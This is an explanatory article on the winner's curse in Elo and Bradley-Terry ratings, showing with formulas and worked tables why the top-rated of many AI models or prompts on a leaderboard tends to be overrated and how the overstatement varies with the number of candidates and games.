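# Why the top-rated of many candidates is overrated: the winner's curse in Elo ratings

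## Ratings, true strength and luck

The winner's curse in Elo ratings is the tendency of the highest-rated of many candidates to be rated above its true strength. It appears when someone rates several candidates from a limited number of games, each decided partly by luck, and then picks the one with the highest rating. Elo ratings began in chess, but the candidates are now often AI models, or prompts, agents and programs that a developer has to choose among. In these cases, a game is a comparison in which a person, another AI model or an automatic test picks the better of two outputs.

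The top rating tends to be too high even when nobody cheats or makes a mistake and every rating is right on average. A candidate reaches the top partly by being good and partly through a lucky run, and nothing in the rating separates the two.

### Games and the Elo formula

A game has two candidates and ends in a win, a loss or a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, the public website of the same name, which ranks language models. A visitor types in any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because thousands of strangers are unlikely to share a marking scheme, but most can pick the answer they prefer.

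Turning a pile of such results into one number per candidate is an old problem in chess. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, worked out the system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the world federation in 1970. In its usual modern form, the chance that candidate A beats candidate B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

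With equal ratings, the chance of winning is 50%. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Where ties are possible, the formula gives the expected score, with a tie counting as half a win. The model is crude because it has no separate probability for a draw, but it still produces fairly reasonable approximations, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in *Chance*, a magazine of the American Statistical Association.

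After each game both ratings move. If E is the score that the formula predicted for a candidate and S is the score it got (1, ½ or 0), the new rating is

R + K(S − E)

where K is a constant that fixes how far one result can shift a rating. Suppose a candidate rated 1500 meets one rated 1600, with K set at 32. The formula gives the weaker candidate an expected score of 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20 points, and stands at 1520. If it loses, it drops by 32 × 0.36, about 12 points, to 1488. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. An upset therefore shifts the ratings more than an expected result does, and a candidate whose rating is too low will, over many games, tend to climb.

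This running update is easy to compute, which mattered when chess officials worked with pocket calculators, but it gives recent games more weight than early ones. Suppose a candidate starts at 1500 and plays twenty games against opponents who all stay at 1500, again with K at 32, winning ten and losing ten. It finishes at about 1452 if the wins all come first and at about 1548 if the losses do. Against evenly matched opponents, the rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of a little over 50 points, however many games the candidate plays. Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for a chess player, who may improve or decline over the years, but it only adds noise to the rating of a fixed AI model, whose strength stays the same from the first game to the last.

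### Fitting all the games together

The alternative to a running update is to estimate all the strengths at once from the full record. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses the same win-probability curve as Elo. (Statisticians usually write it with natural logarithms; multiplying their coefficients by about 174 gives Elo points.) A computer finds the strengths that make the full set of results most probable. With those strengths, each candidate's expected number of wins over the games it played equals the number it actually won. The order of the games does not affect the estimates.

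For example, suppose candidates A, B and C each play 100 games against each of the other two, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in 64 games each. Taken one pair at a time, these results are inconsistent: A is 100 points better than B and B is 100 better than C, but A is only 100 better than C. Fitting all the results together gives a compromise, with A 67 points above B and B 67 above C. With those gaps, A should win about 60 games against B and 68 against C, for a total of 128, which matches A's actual total.

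The joint fit can also compare candidates that have rarely played each other. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published in early 2024, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had played each other only 30 times, but each had played hundreds of games against other models, and those games provide a good deal of information about the gap between the two.

Chatbot Arena began with the running update and later dropped it. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration on the site's own votes, in which replaying the same games in reverse order shifted the models' ratings substantially. The operators' announcement of the change, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported significantly more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals from the Bradley-Terry fit. People still call the ratings on such leaderboards "Elo scores",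 and they are still on Elo's scale, but they usually come from the joint fit. This removes the noise caused by the order of play, but not the noise caused by the limited number of games.

### What a candidate's true strength is

ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* describes a model in which each player has a true strength but comes to each game with a performance strength for that day, which may be higher or lower. The player with the higher performance strength is expected to win. The rating is meant to be an unbiased estimator of the true strength, which means that its errors average out to zero.

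True strength is harder to define for AI models and prompts, because they have no strength apart from the contest. The workable definition is the rating a candidate would reach after unlimited games against the same opponents under the same judge. Chiang and colleagues define a model's "true score" similarly, as a quantity that depends on the whole distribution of pairs and votes.

The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, because adding 200 points to every rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1500 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale, for instance by setting one candidate's rating to a chosen value. For the same reason, comparing a 1500 on one leaderboard with a 1500 on another is meaningless.

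A candidate's true strength also depends on its opponents. Suppose a candidate wins 64% of its games against X and 36% against Y, though X and Y are both rated 1500. This can happen when one candidate's strengths fit another's weaknesses. Over many games, the candidate's rating tends to 1600 if it plays only X, 1400 if it plays only Y, and 1500 if it plays them equally often. Each of these values is its true strength against that mix of opponents. To handle this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote so that every pair of models counts equally, however often the site showed that pair.

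True strength is also defined relative to the judge. If an AI judge favours long answers, a long-winded model has a high true strength under that judge, and playing more games will not remove that advantage. This may not be the quality anybody wanted to measure, but that is a problem with the judge rather than a matter of luck. Luck is the part of a rating that would average out over unlimited games. It comes from which questions came up, who voted, and which of its many possible answers the model produced.

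### Identical candidates, different ratings

The effect of luck is easiest to see when the candidates are identical. If the same model is entered under two names, and each copy plays 100 games against equally strong opponents whose ratings are known to be 1500, each copy has a 50% chance of winning any game. The two copies will finish with the same number of wins only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, one will be rated higher than the other. On average, their ratings will differ by 39 points. If one copy wins 53 games and the other wins 47, their ratings will be 1521 and 1479, which would wrongly imply that the first has a 56% chance of beating the second.

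Now suppose that eight copies enter, each with a true strength of 1500, and that each plays 100 games against equal opponents of known rating. Each game is then like a coin toss, so the number of wins in 100 games has a standard deviation of five. Near an even score, each extra win adds about seven points to the rating, so the ratings have a standard deviation of about 35 points. The table shows a typical outcome.

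| Candidate | Wins in 100 games | Rating | True strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 57 | 1549 | 1500 | +49 |
| B | 54 | 1528 | 1500 | +28 |
| H | 52 | 1514 | 1500 | +14 |
| A | 51 | 1507 | 1500 | +7 |
| D | 49 | 1493 | 1500 | −7 |
| G | 48 | 1486 | 1500 | −14 |
| C | 46 | 1472 | 1500 | −28 |
| E | 43 | 1451 | 1500 | −49 |

When the whole contest is repeated many times, the highest of the eight ratings is on average about 49 points too high, and it is above 1500 more than 99% of the time. Someone who keeps candidate F because of its rating will expect it to win 57% of its games against opponents rated 1500, but it will win only half.

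The eight ratings themselves are sound. Anyone who had picked candidate F by name before the first game, and then looked up its rating in repetition after repetition, would have found it too high about as often as too low, with an average of 1500. The error comes in with the decision to look at whichever candidate finished first. (The last-placed candidate is too low by the same 49 points, though that seldom troubles anyone, since nobody keeps it.)

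Eight identical candidates are an extreme case, in which the winner's lead is all luck. When the candidates differ in strength, some of the lead is real, and the top-rated one may well be the best. But the leaderboard looks the same in both cases.

### Where the name comes from

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. According to *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, it first appeared in a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to know why companies earned so little on drilling rights they had won at sealed-bid sales, especially in the Gulf of Mexico.

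Their explanation, as the economist Richard Thaler retells it in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), starts with a parcel of land whose drilling rights are worth the same to every bidder. Each company's experts estimate that value. The estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the rights' value. Bids did vary widely at a 1969 sale in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

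It is less clear whether the oil companies actually lost money. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, and another of the same sales that found profits under different assumptions about prices and interest. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, which was too low, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

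Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse in auctions. The winner may pay more than the prize is worth, or the prize may be worth less than the winner estimated, which can happen even when the winner makes a profit. Only the second form applies to ratings, which involve no payment.

In the auction, many rivals each estimate the value of one object, whereas on a leaderboard a single chooser takes the highest-rated of many. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this second situation in business decisions. It showed that someone who ranks options by unbiased estimates of their value and takes the top one should expect to be disappointed on average, even without an auction or competitors. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse, but the older term "winner's curse" is now used for it too, as in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which applies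 it to a company that tests several versions of a product and adopts the one with the best result.

A bidder who understands the winner's curse can bid less, and Thaler notes that the curse would not occur if all bidders were rational. Someone who picks the top candidate from a table of ratings has no bid to lower, but can lower their estimate of how good that candidate is. If the ratings are equally noisy, the top candidate is still the best choice given the ratings.

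## What exactly is overstated

The top rating can exceed the winner's true strength or the true strength of the best candidate in the group. These two errors differ whenever the winner is not the best candidate. People also quote the winner's lead over the average candidate, which is partly real, and a developer may care most about how much weaker the winner is than the best candidate. Papers on the winner's curse do not all measure the same quantity.

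### Four quantities

Suppose four candidates finish a contest as follows. (In practice nobody sees the column of true strengths.)

| Candidate | True strength | Rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1550 | 1535 | −15 |
| B | 1520 | 1570 | +50 |
| C | 1490 | 1475 | −15 |
| D | 1480 | 1460 | −20 |

B has the highest rating, so the developer keeps B, although A is really the strongest. Four numbers describe the outcome:

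- The overstatement is the winner's rating minus its own true strength, here 1570 − 1520 = 50 points. B will do worse in future games than its rating implies.
- The excess over the best is the winner's rating minus the true strength of the best candidate, 1570 − 1550 = 20 points. Anyone who takes the top rating as a measure of the best candidate in the field makes this error.
- The lead over the average is the winner's rating minus the average true strength, 1570 − 1510 = 60 points. Only part of it is error, since B really is 10 points better than average.
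- The lost strength is the best candidate's true strength minus the winner's, 1550 − 1520 = 30 points. Decision theorists call it regret. The ratings affect it only by deciding who wins.

The overstatement always equals the excess over the best plus the lost strength (50 = 20 + 30). The lead over the average equals the overstatement plus the winner's real lead (60 = 50 + 10). In a single contest the overstatement can be negative, because a candidate can win despite bad luck. From here on, "overstatement" means the average over many repetitions of the whole contest.

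Berman and colleagues call the overstatement the "selective" winner's curse and the excess over the best the "global" one, and note that earlier papers used both definitions. The distinction matters because a remedy for one quantity can make another worse. In their simulations, using half the data to pick the winner and the other half to measure it brought the overstatement close to zero, but increased the lost strength because a choice based on half the data is more often wrong. Keeping the top scorer with no correction lost the least strength.

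A company with a working version usually wants to know how much better the winner is than that version. The company did not choose the old version for its rating in this contest, so that rating is right on average. The difference between the two ratings therefore overstates the improvement by as much as the winner's rating is overstated.

### Why the overstatement is never negative

The proof needs only one assumption, that every rating is unbiased. Write R for a rating and T for a true strength, and let w be the winner and b the truly best candidate. In every contest R_w is at least as large as R_b, because the winner has the highest rating, and T_w is at most T_b, because no candidate is stronger than the best. Therefore

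R_w − T_w ≥ R_w − T_b ≥ R_b − T_b

If we repeat the contest many times with the same candidates, the last term averages zero, because b is always the same candidate and its rating is unbiased. So on average, neither the overstatement (the first term) nor the excess over the best (the middle term) can be negative. Unbiased ratings do not make the first term average zero, because the winner w can change from one repetition to the next, and it changes in favour of whoever was lucky.

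*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this argument in two lines. The argument does not require the rating errors to follow a bell curve, have the same spread or be independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves the same result for AI models that all answer the same test questions, where a lucky draw of questions can help several models at once.

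The overstatement is zero only if the truly best candidate is certain to get the top rating. That happens when there is one candidate, when the ratings contain no noise, or when luck moves all the ratings up or down together. De la Pena and colleagues note that it also happens when the best candidate's lead is too large for any run of luck to overturn. In pairwise games an upset is always possible, so the overstatement never reaches zero, but it can become negligible. With two candidates 200 points apart and a rating noise of 40 points, it is about 0.04 of a point.

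At the other extreme, all the candidates are equally strong, and the overstatement is as large as it can be for a given amount of noise. The winner's luck can never exceed that of the luckiest candidate, and among equally strong candidates the luckiest one wins.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse is the same result for any choice between options whose values are estimated. For a company choosing between projects, the equivalent of true strength is a project's true value, which is what the company would find if it had unlimited time, money and computing power to study the project. Finding that value would cost millions, so the company might pay for a $50,000 study instead. The result holds as long as the estimates are "conditionally unbiased", which means that for any given set of true values, each estimate is right on average.

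Smith and Winkler call the result minus the estimate "postdecision surprise", so the overstatement is the average surprise with its sign reversed. A company that has built one factory sees a single result, which combines the project's true value with later luck, so the curse is visible only in an average over many such decisions. Someone who has picked an AI model can have it play more games to get a better estimate of its strength.

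The assumption of unbiased estimates matters because biased estimates can show gains where none exist. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated refugee placement so that no rule for assigning refugees to cities could raise employment above the level from random assignment. A common method, which uses a statistical model to predict how each refugee would have fared in other cities, still estimated gains of around 60%. They also constructed cases in which biased predictions produced large false gains even though the rule was chosen and evaluated on separate data. Their criticism does not apply to simpler tests in which everyone gets the same treatment and the analyst averages the outcomes for each treatment, because those averages are unbiased.

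Elo ratings only approximately fit that simpler case, because the scale stretches as win rates move away from 50%. For a strong candidate, a few extra wins add more points than the same number of extra losses takes away. After 100 games against opponents who all have the same known rating, a candidate that should win 75% of its games will be rated about 2 points too high on average, which is small compared with the noise of about 40 points. The running update can have a much larger bias, because it keeps newcomers' ratings close to their starting value. A candidate with a true strength of 1700 that starts at 1500 and plays only a few games may top the table and still be rated too low.

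### How much of the lead is luck

The proof gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how much the candidates' true strengths differ and how noisy their ratings are. In the simplest model, true strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a group average m, with standard deviation τ. Each rating is the true strength plus independent luck, which is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

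The variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). Let e_N be the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's rating then exceeds the group average by an average of

e_N · √(τ² + σ²)

To find how much of this lead is real, consider the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences. Statisticians call it the reliability:

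reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If a candidate has a rating R, its expected true strength is

m + reliability × (R − m)

To show this, let U be the candidate's true strength minus the value that the formula gives. The covariance of U with the rating is τ² − reliability × (τ² + σ²), which is zero. In this model, zero covariance means that U and the rating are independent, so U averages zero whatever the rating is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same formula to reward models, AI models that score another model's answers, to estimate how much of a high score would remain under a perfect scorer.

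The formula also holds for the winner. Winning means that everyone else's rating was lower, but the other ratings carry no information about the winner's strength, because the candidates are independent. On average, then, the winner's lead divides into

real difference: e_N · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck: e_N · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

and the luck is the overstatement. The two parts are in the ratio τ² to σ², so doubling the noise relative to the spread of true strength makes luck four times as large relative to the real difference.

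For example, suppose 20 candidates have true strengths that average 1500 with a standard deviation of 30 points. Suppose also that the noise in their ratings has a standard deviation of 40 points, about what remains after 75 games against evenly matched opponents of known rating. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 points and a reliability of 0.36. For 20 candidates, e_N is about 1.87.

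| Quantity | Formula | Average, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead over the average | e_N · √(τ² + σ²) | 93 |
| Real part of that lead | e_N · τ² / √(τ² + σ²) | 34 |
| Overstatement (luck) | e_N · σ² / √(τ² + σ²) | 60 |
| Best candidate's true lead over the average | e_N · τ | 56 |
| Excess over the best | e_N · (√(τ² + σ²) − τ) | 37 |
| Lost strength | e_N · (τ − τ² / √(τ² + σ²)) | 22 |

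The winner has an average rating of 1593 but an average true strength of only 1534, while the strongest of the 20 candidates has an average true strength of 1556. A rating of 1593 implies that the winner would beat an average candidate in 63% of games, but it would actually win about 55%. Even the strongest candidate would win only about 58%, so the group usually contains no candidate as strong as the top rating implies.

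These are averages, and a particular winner can be better or worse. In this model, a candidate rated 1593 has an average true strength of 1534, with a standard deviation of 24 points. It has about an 8% chance of being below the group average, and less than a 1% chance of being as strong as its rating.

The essay *Why the tails come apart* uses a graph to explain why the top-rated candidate can differ from the best one. With ratings on the horizontal axis and true strengths on the vertical axis, the candidates form roughly a tilted ellipse. The winner is the point furthest to the right and the best candidate is the highest point. These are usually different points because the ellipse's edge is rounded. The best basketball players are not the very tallest for the same reason.

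### Identical candidates and perfect ratings

If the candidates are identical, τ is zero, so the real part of the lead is also zero and the overstatement is e_N · σ. For the eight copies of one model that each played 100 games, the noise is about 35 points and the overstatement about 49. The winner's rating also exceeds the best candidate's true strength by about 49 points, but choosing the winner loses no strength, because all the copies are equally good.

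If the ratings are perfect, σ is zero and the winner is the best candidate. Its lead over the average is e_N · τ, and the overstatement, the excess over the best and the lost strength are all zero.

Between these extremes, the overstatement shrinks as the spread of true strength grows, while the lost strength rises and then falls. With 20 candidates and a noise of 40 points, the overstatement is 75 points when the candidates are identical, 60 when the spread is 30 points, and 28 when it is 100. The lost strength in the same three cases is 0, 22 and 13 points. It peaks at about 22 points, when the spread is a little over 30.

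### Why the winner can still be the right choice

An overrated candidate can still be the best one available. When all the ratings are equally noisy, a candidate's expected true strength rises with its rating. In the example with 20 candidates, each extra rating point adds 0.36 of a point to the expected strength. A runner-up rated 10 points below the winner is therefore likely to be overrated too, and on average it is 3.6 points weaker. Passing over the winner because its rating is probably too high would mean choosing a candidate that is probably worse. (If some candidates have played far fewer games than others, the top rating may belong to a noisy newcomer, and this argument fails.)

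In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated how often the winner is really the best of three evenly spaced candidates. When the rating noise is 40 points and neighbouring candidates are 40 points apart, the winner is the best 73% of the time and the overstatement is about 22 points. When neighbours are 80 points apart, those figures are 92% and about 8 points. An error in the original paper's simulation had made the overstatement in the first case look less than half as large.

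When the choice is wrong, it usually costs little, since a weaker candidate seldom overtakes a much stronger one. For two candidates whose true strengths differ by d, Berman and colleagues give a formula for the average lost strength. With equally noisy ratings, it is

d · Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The second factor is the chance of picking the weaker candidate. With a noise of 40 points and a gap of 10, that chance is 43%, but a mistake costs only 10 points, so the average loss is about 4. With a gap of 100 points, a mistake is ten times as costly but happens only 4% of the time, and the average loss is again about 4. The worst gap is a little over 40 points, where the average loss is just under 10.

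Researchers who train AI models with reward models meet the same problem, which they call "regressional Goodhart" after Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as apparently the easiest to deal with. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), if independent noise is the only fault in a measure, selecting harder on it must still improve the true result, though by less than the measured improvement. In that paper's experiments, the true result did not always improve, so noise could not have been the only fault. Similarly, if candidates with higher ratings turn out to be weaker, luck alone is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should suspect the judge or the choice of opponents.

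The overstatement matters more when the winner is compared with something outside the contest. Suppose the developer in the example already uses a model whose true strength is known from thousands of games to be 1550. Going by the winner's rating of 1593, switching would gain 43 points. The winner is the best choice among the 20 candidates, but its expected true strength is 1534, so switching would lose 16 points on average.

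## How the overstatement grows with candidates and shrinks with games

Among identical candidates the overstatement is e_N · σ, so it depends only on how many candidates compete and how noisy their ratings are. The noise matters far more, since cutting each candidate's games to a quarter roughly doubles the overstatement, as does going from 10 candidates to 1,000. More candidates and fewer games also increase the overstatement when the candidates differ in strength.

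### More candidates

The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula for the averages of sorted draws from a standard normal distribution, which for the highest of N draws becomes

e_N = N ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The highest draw is at x when one draw lands there and the other N − 1 fall below it, each with probability Φ(x). The formula multiplies by N because any of the draws could be the highest.

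For most values of N, a computer has to evaluate the integral numerically. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for any N from 2 to 100 million: e_N ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

| Candidates (N) | e_N | Upper bound √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
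| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound in the last column has a short proof. Take any positive number θ, and let M be the highest of the N draws. Then e^(θM) is one of the N terms e^(θx), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(θ²/2), so e^(θM) averages at most N · e^(θ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, which gives

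e^(θ · e_N) ≤ N · e^(θ²/2), and therefore e_N ≤ (ln N)/θ + θ/2

The right-hand side has its minimum value, √(2 ln N), at θ = √(2 ln N). The proof doesn't require the draws to be independent. De la Pena and colleagues prove the same bound for total scores under any noise whose extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution. They also simulated the highest total under uniform noise and under coin-toss noise, and the two curves nearly overlapped.

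e_N grows slowly because extreme luck is rare under a bell curve. About one standard normal draw in 44 is above 2, one in 740 is above 3, and one in 32,000 is above 4. Each further step therefore takes a larger multiple of candidates than the last. It takes about 4 candidates for e_N to reach 1, 27 to reach 2, 440 to reach 3, 18,000 to reach 4 and 2 million to reach 5. e_N still has no upper limit, because a normal draw can take any value.

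The overstatement also becomes more predictable as the number of candidates grows. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a second formula, for the standard deviation of the highest draw. This standard deviation falls from about 0.59 with 10 draws to 0.35 with 1,000. If 1,000 identical candidates have a rating noise of 35 points, the top rating will be about 113 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

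Unlike normal noise, the number of lucky wins is limited, because a candidate can't win more games than it plays. But a candidate that wins every game has no finite Bradley-Terry rating, because a higher strength always makes a perfect record more probable. If 1,000 identical candidates play 10 games each, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them wins all 10.

### More games

The noise of a fitted rating follows from how much one game reveals. Suppose a candidate plays an opponent of known rating and has a probability p of winning. The fit maximises the sum of the logarithms of the results' probabilities. One game contributes ln p after a win and ln(1 − p) after a loss. When the candidate's rating changes, this contribution changes at the rate

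(S − p) / s, where s = 400 / ln 10 ≈ 174

and S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The Elo update moves a rating in proportion to the same quantity. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that Elo's formula is the only win-probability curve, apart from rescaling, for which the two match exactly.

At the true strength this rate averages zero, and its variance is p(1 − p)/s². Statisticians call that variance the Fisher information in the game. Information adds up over independent games, and after a fair number of games the variance of the fitted rating is close to 1 divided by the total. With n games, then,

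σ ≈ s / √(n · p(1 − p))

For even games, p is ½ and the noise is 2s/√n, or about 347/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many games. The noise is 78 points after 20 games, 35 after 100 and 6.3 after 3,000.

Lopsided games give less information about a candidate's rating, because the favourite usually wins whatever its exact strength. After 100 games, the noise in the rating is 35 points against equal opponents, 41 against opponents 200 points away, 60 at 400 points and 175 at 800 points. A candidate needs three times as many games against opponents 400 points away as against equals for the same precision. Ties reduce the noise because they make the score vary less. If a third of the games between equals end in ties, the noise after 100 games is about 28 points.

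The formula also assumes that the opponents' ratings are exact, but in practice they are estimates too, and their errors carry over into the candidate's rating. If a candidate plays 100 games against a single opponent whose own rating has a noise of 35 points, the two variances add and the candidate's noise is about 49 points. If the 100 games are split among ten such opponents with independent errors, those errors largely cancel and the noise is about 36 points. This extra noise increases the overstatement only if the candidates face different opponents. If they all play the same opponents equally often, an error in an opponent's rating shifts every candidate's rating about equally and gives none of them an advantage.

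Multiplying the noise by e_N gives the overstatement for identical candidates in even games:

| Candidates | 20 games each | 100 games each | 500 games each | 3,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 120 | 53 | 24 | 10 |
| 20 | 145 | 65 | 29 | 12 |
| 100 | 195 | 87 | 39 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 252 | 113 | 50 | 21 |

A developer who goes from 10 candidates to 100 can cancel the resulting increase in overstatement by giving each candidate about 2.7 times as many games. The total number of games then rises about 27-fold, mostly because there are ten times as many candidates to test.

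The figures for 20 games are somewhat too low when there are many candidates, because each extra win adds more Elo points when the win rate is already high. Among 1,000 identical candidates that play 20 games each, the best record is most often 17 wins, which gives a rating about 300 points too high rather than 252.

The overstatement falls faster with more games when candidates differ in true strength. For 20 candidates whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 30 points, it is about 49 points after 100 games each, 7 after 1,000 and 2.5 after 3,000, compared with 65, 21 and 12 for identical candidates. Once the noise is well below the spread of true strength, the overstatement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of games per candidate, because weaker candidates rarely get lucky enough to overtake the best.

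Among identical candidates, the leader's number of lucky wins keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of games. With ten candidates, the leader has about 7.7 more wins than its strength justifies after 100 games and 15.4 more after 400, so the excess falls from 7.7% of its games to 3.8%. De la Pena and colleagues show that the first quarter of the observations produces about half of the final excess, and the first 1% about a tenth. They also say that the bias accumulates mainly in roughly the first √n observations, which is inconsistent with their own result. For 10,000 observations, √n is 100, and that first 1% produces only about a tenth of the excess.

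In a round-robin, where every candidate plays every other candidate once, adding candidates also adds games. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) traces work on the top score in such tournaments back to 1963 but notes that the topic has received relatively little attention. If the candidates are equally strong and their ratings come from a joint fit, the winner's rating exceeds the group average by about e_N · 347/√N points. That is 145 points with 20 candidates, 87 with 100 and 36 with 1,000. The overstatement shrinks as candidates are added, but the tournament grows from 190 games with 20 candidates to 499,500 with 1,000.

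### Why running Elo ratings stay noisy

These results apply to ratings from a joint fit. A running Elo rating with a fixed K keeps fluctuating no matter how many games the candidate plays, so beyond a certain point, more games do not reduce the overstatement.

To see how large the fluctuations are, suppose that a candidate keeps playing opponents whose ratings are correct, never change and equal its own true strength. Let x be the error in its rating before a game. It really has an even chance of winning, but the Elo formula predicts a score of about ½ + x/(4s), since that is the slope of the curve near an even game. After the game, the error is

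x_new ≈ (1 − K/(4s)) · x + K · (S − ½)

The first term pulls the rating back towards the true strength. With K at 32, each game removes about 4.6% of the error. The second term is luck, which adds or subtracts 16 points. In the long run the two balance. If V is the variance of the error, then V must be the same before and after a game:

V = (1 − K/(4s))² · V + K²/4

K/(4s) is small, so its square hardly matters, and dropping it leaves V = K·s/2. The noise is therefore

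σ ≈ √(K·s/2) = √(K · 400 / (2 ln 10))

or about 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4. If the opponents are stronger or weaker, the pull and the variance of the luck shrink by the same factor, so the noise levels off at the same value but takes longer to get there.

In the long run, a running rating is as noisy as a joint fit to 8s/K even games, which is 43 games at K = 32 and 347 at K = 4. If ten identical candidates play 3,000 games each, the top running rating at K = 32 is about 81 points too high, compared with 10 points for the top fitted rating. After 30,000 games each, the top running rating is still about 81 points too high, while the top fitted rating is only 3 points too high.

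A smaller K lowers the noise but makes the rating slower to reach the right level. The gap between a rating and the true strength shrinks by about 63% every 4s/K games, which is 22 games at K = 32 and 174 at K = 4. With K = 4, a candidate that starts 200 points too low and plays opponents rated at its starting value will gain only about 20 points in 20 games. Szczecinski found that six years of results had not been enough for the ratings of most national teams in FIFA's men's football ranking to converge. People often set K by rule of thumb, according to *MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament* (Chan, 2022), which derives the value that minimises the mean squared error in a round-robin.

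The derivation assumed that opponents' ratings are fixed, but in most Elo systems they change too. The result is still accurate in that case. Szczecinski takes the same formula, K·s/2, from an earlier analysis of round-robins, *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm* (2022), and tests it in simulations of 30 players whose ratings all change. With K averaging 20, the formula predicts noise of 41.7 points and the simulation gave 42.0. With K at 60, the formula predicts 72 and the simulation gave 76, so its predictions are slightly too low when K is large.

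In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2024) proved that, for any number of players, the distribution of ratings converges and the average error for small K is at most proportional to √K, which agrees with the formula. In their two-player simulations, the error was nearly proportional to √K when K was small and grew faster than √K when K was large. They also found that the stronger player's rating was too high on average and the weaker player's too low. To make this bias visible, they used a very large step, equivalent to a K of about 350 on the usual scale.

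They also proved that a running rating can reach any value if play continues long enough, so a candidate's peak rating can greatly overstate its strength. Over 3,000 games at K = 32, a candidate whose strength never changes will typically peak well over 100 points above its true strength. Picking the highest rating in one candidate's history produces a winner's curse, just as picking the top-rated of many candidates does.

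Averaging each candidate's rating over many games recovers the lost precision without a joint fit. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) proved that, in a version of Elo with capped ratings, this average comes close to the candidate's true strength if K is small enough and an initial settling period is left out. In the linear approximation above, the average over n games has noise of about 347/√n, the same as a joint fit, whatever the value of K. Averaging does not remove the bias, however. Their upper bound on the squared bias is proportional to K, and becomes much looser when strengths differ widely or when parts of the field rarely play each other.

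### Dividing a fixed number of games

A developer with a limited number of games has to choose between testing more candidates and testing each one more thoroughly. Adding candidates raises the chance that a strong one is among them, but leaves fewer games per candidate to identify it.

Suppose the developer can afford 2,000 games against well-matched opponents of known rating and divides them equally among the candidates. New candidates cost nothing to make, and their true strengths have a standard deviation of 30 points. If there are N candidates, each plays 2,000/N games, so the variance of the noise is σ² = 4s² · N/2,000. Putting this into the formulas for the real and lucky parts of the winner's lead gives:

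| Candidates | Games each | Winner's real lead over the average | Overstatement | Winner's rated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 20 | 100 | 37 | 49 | 86 |
| 50 | 40 | 32 | 108 | 141 |
| 100 | 20 | 27 | 182 | 209 |

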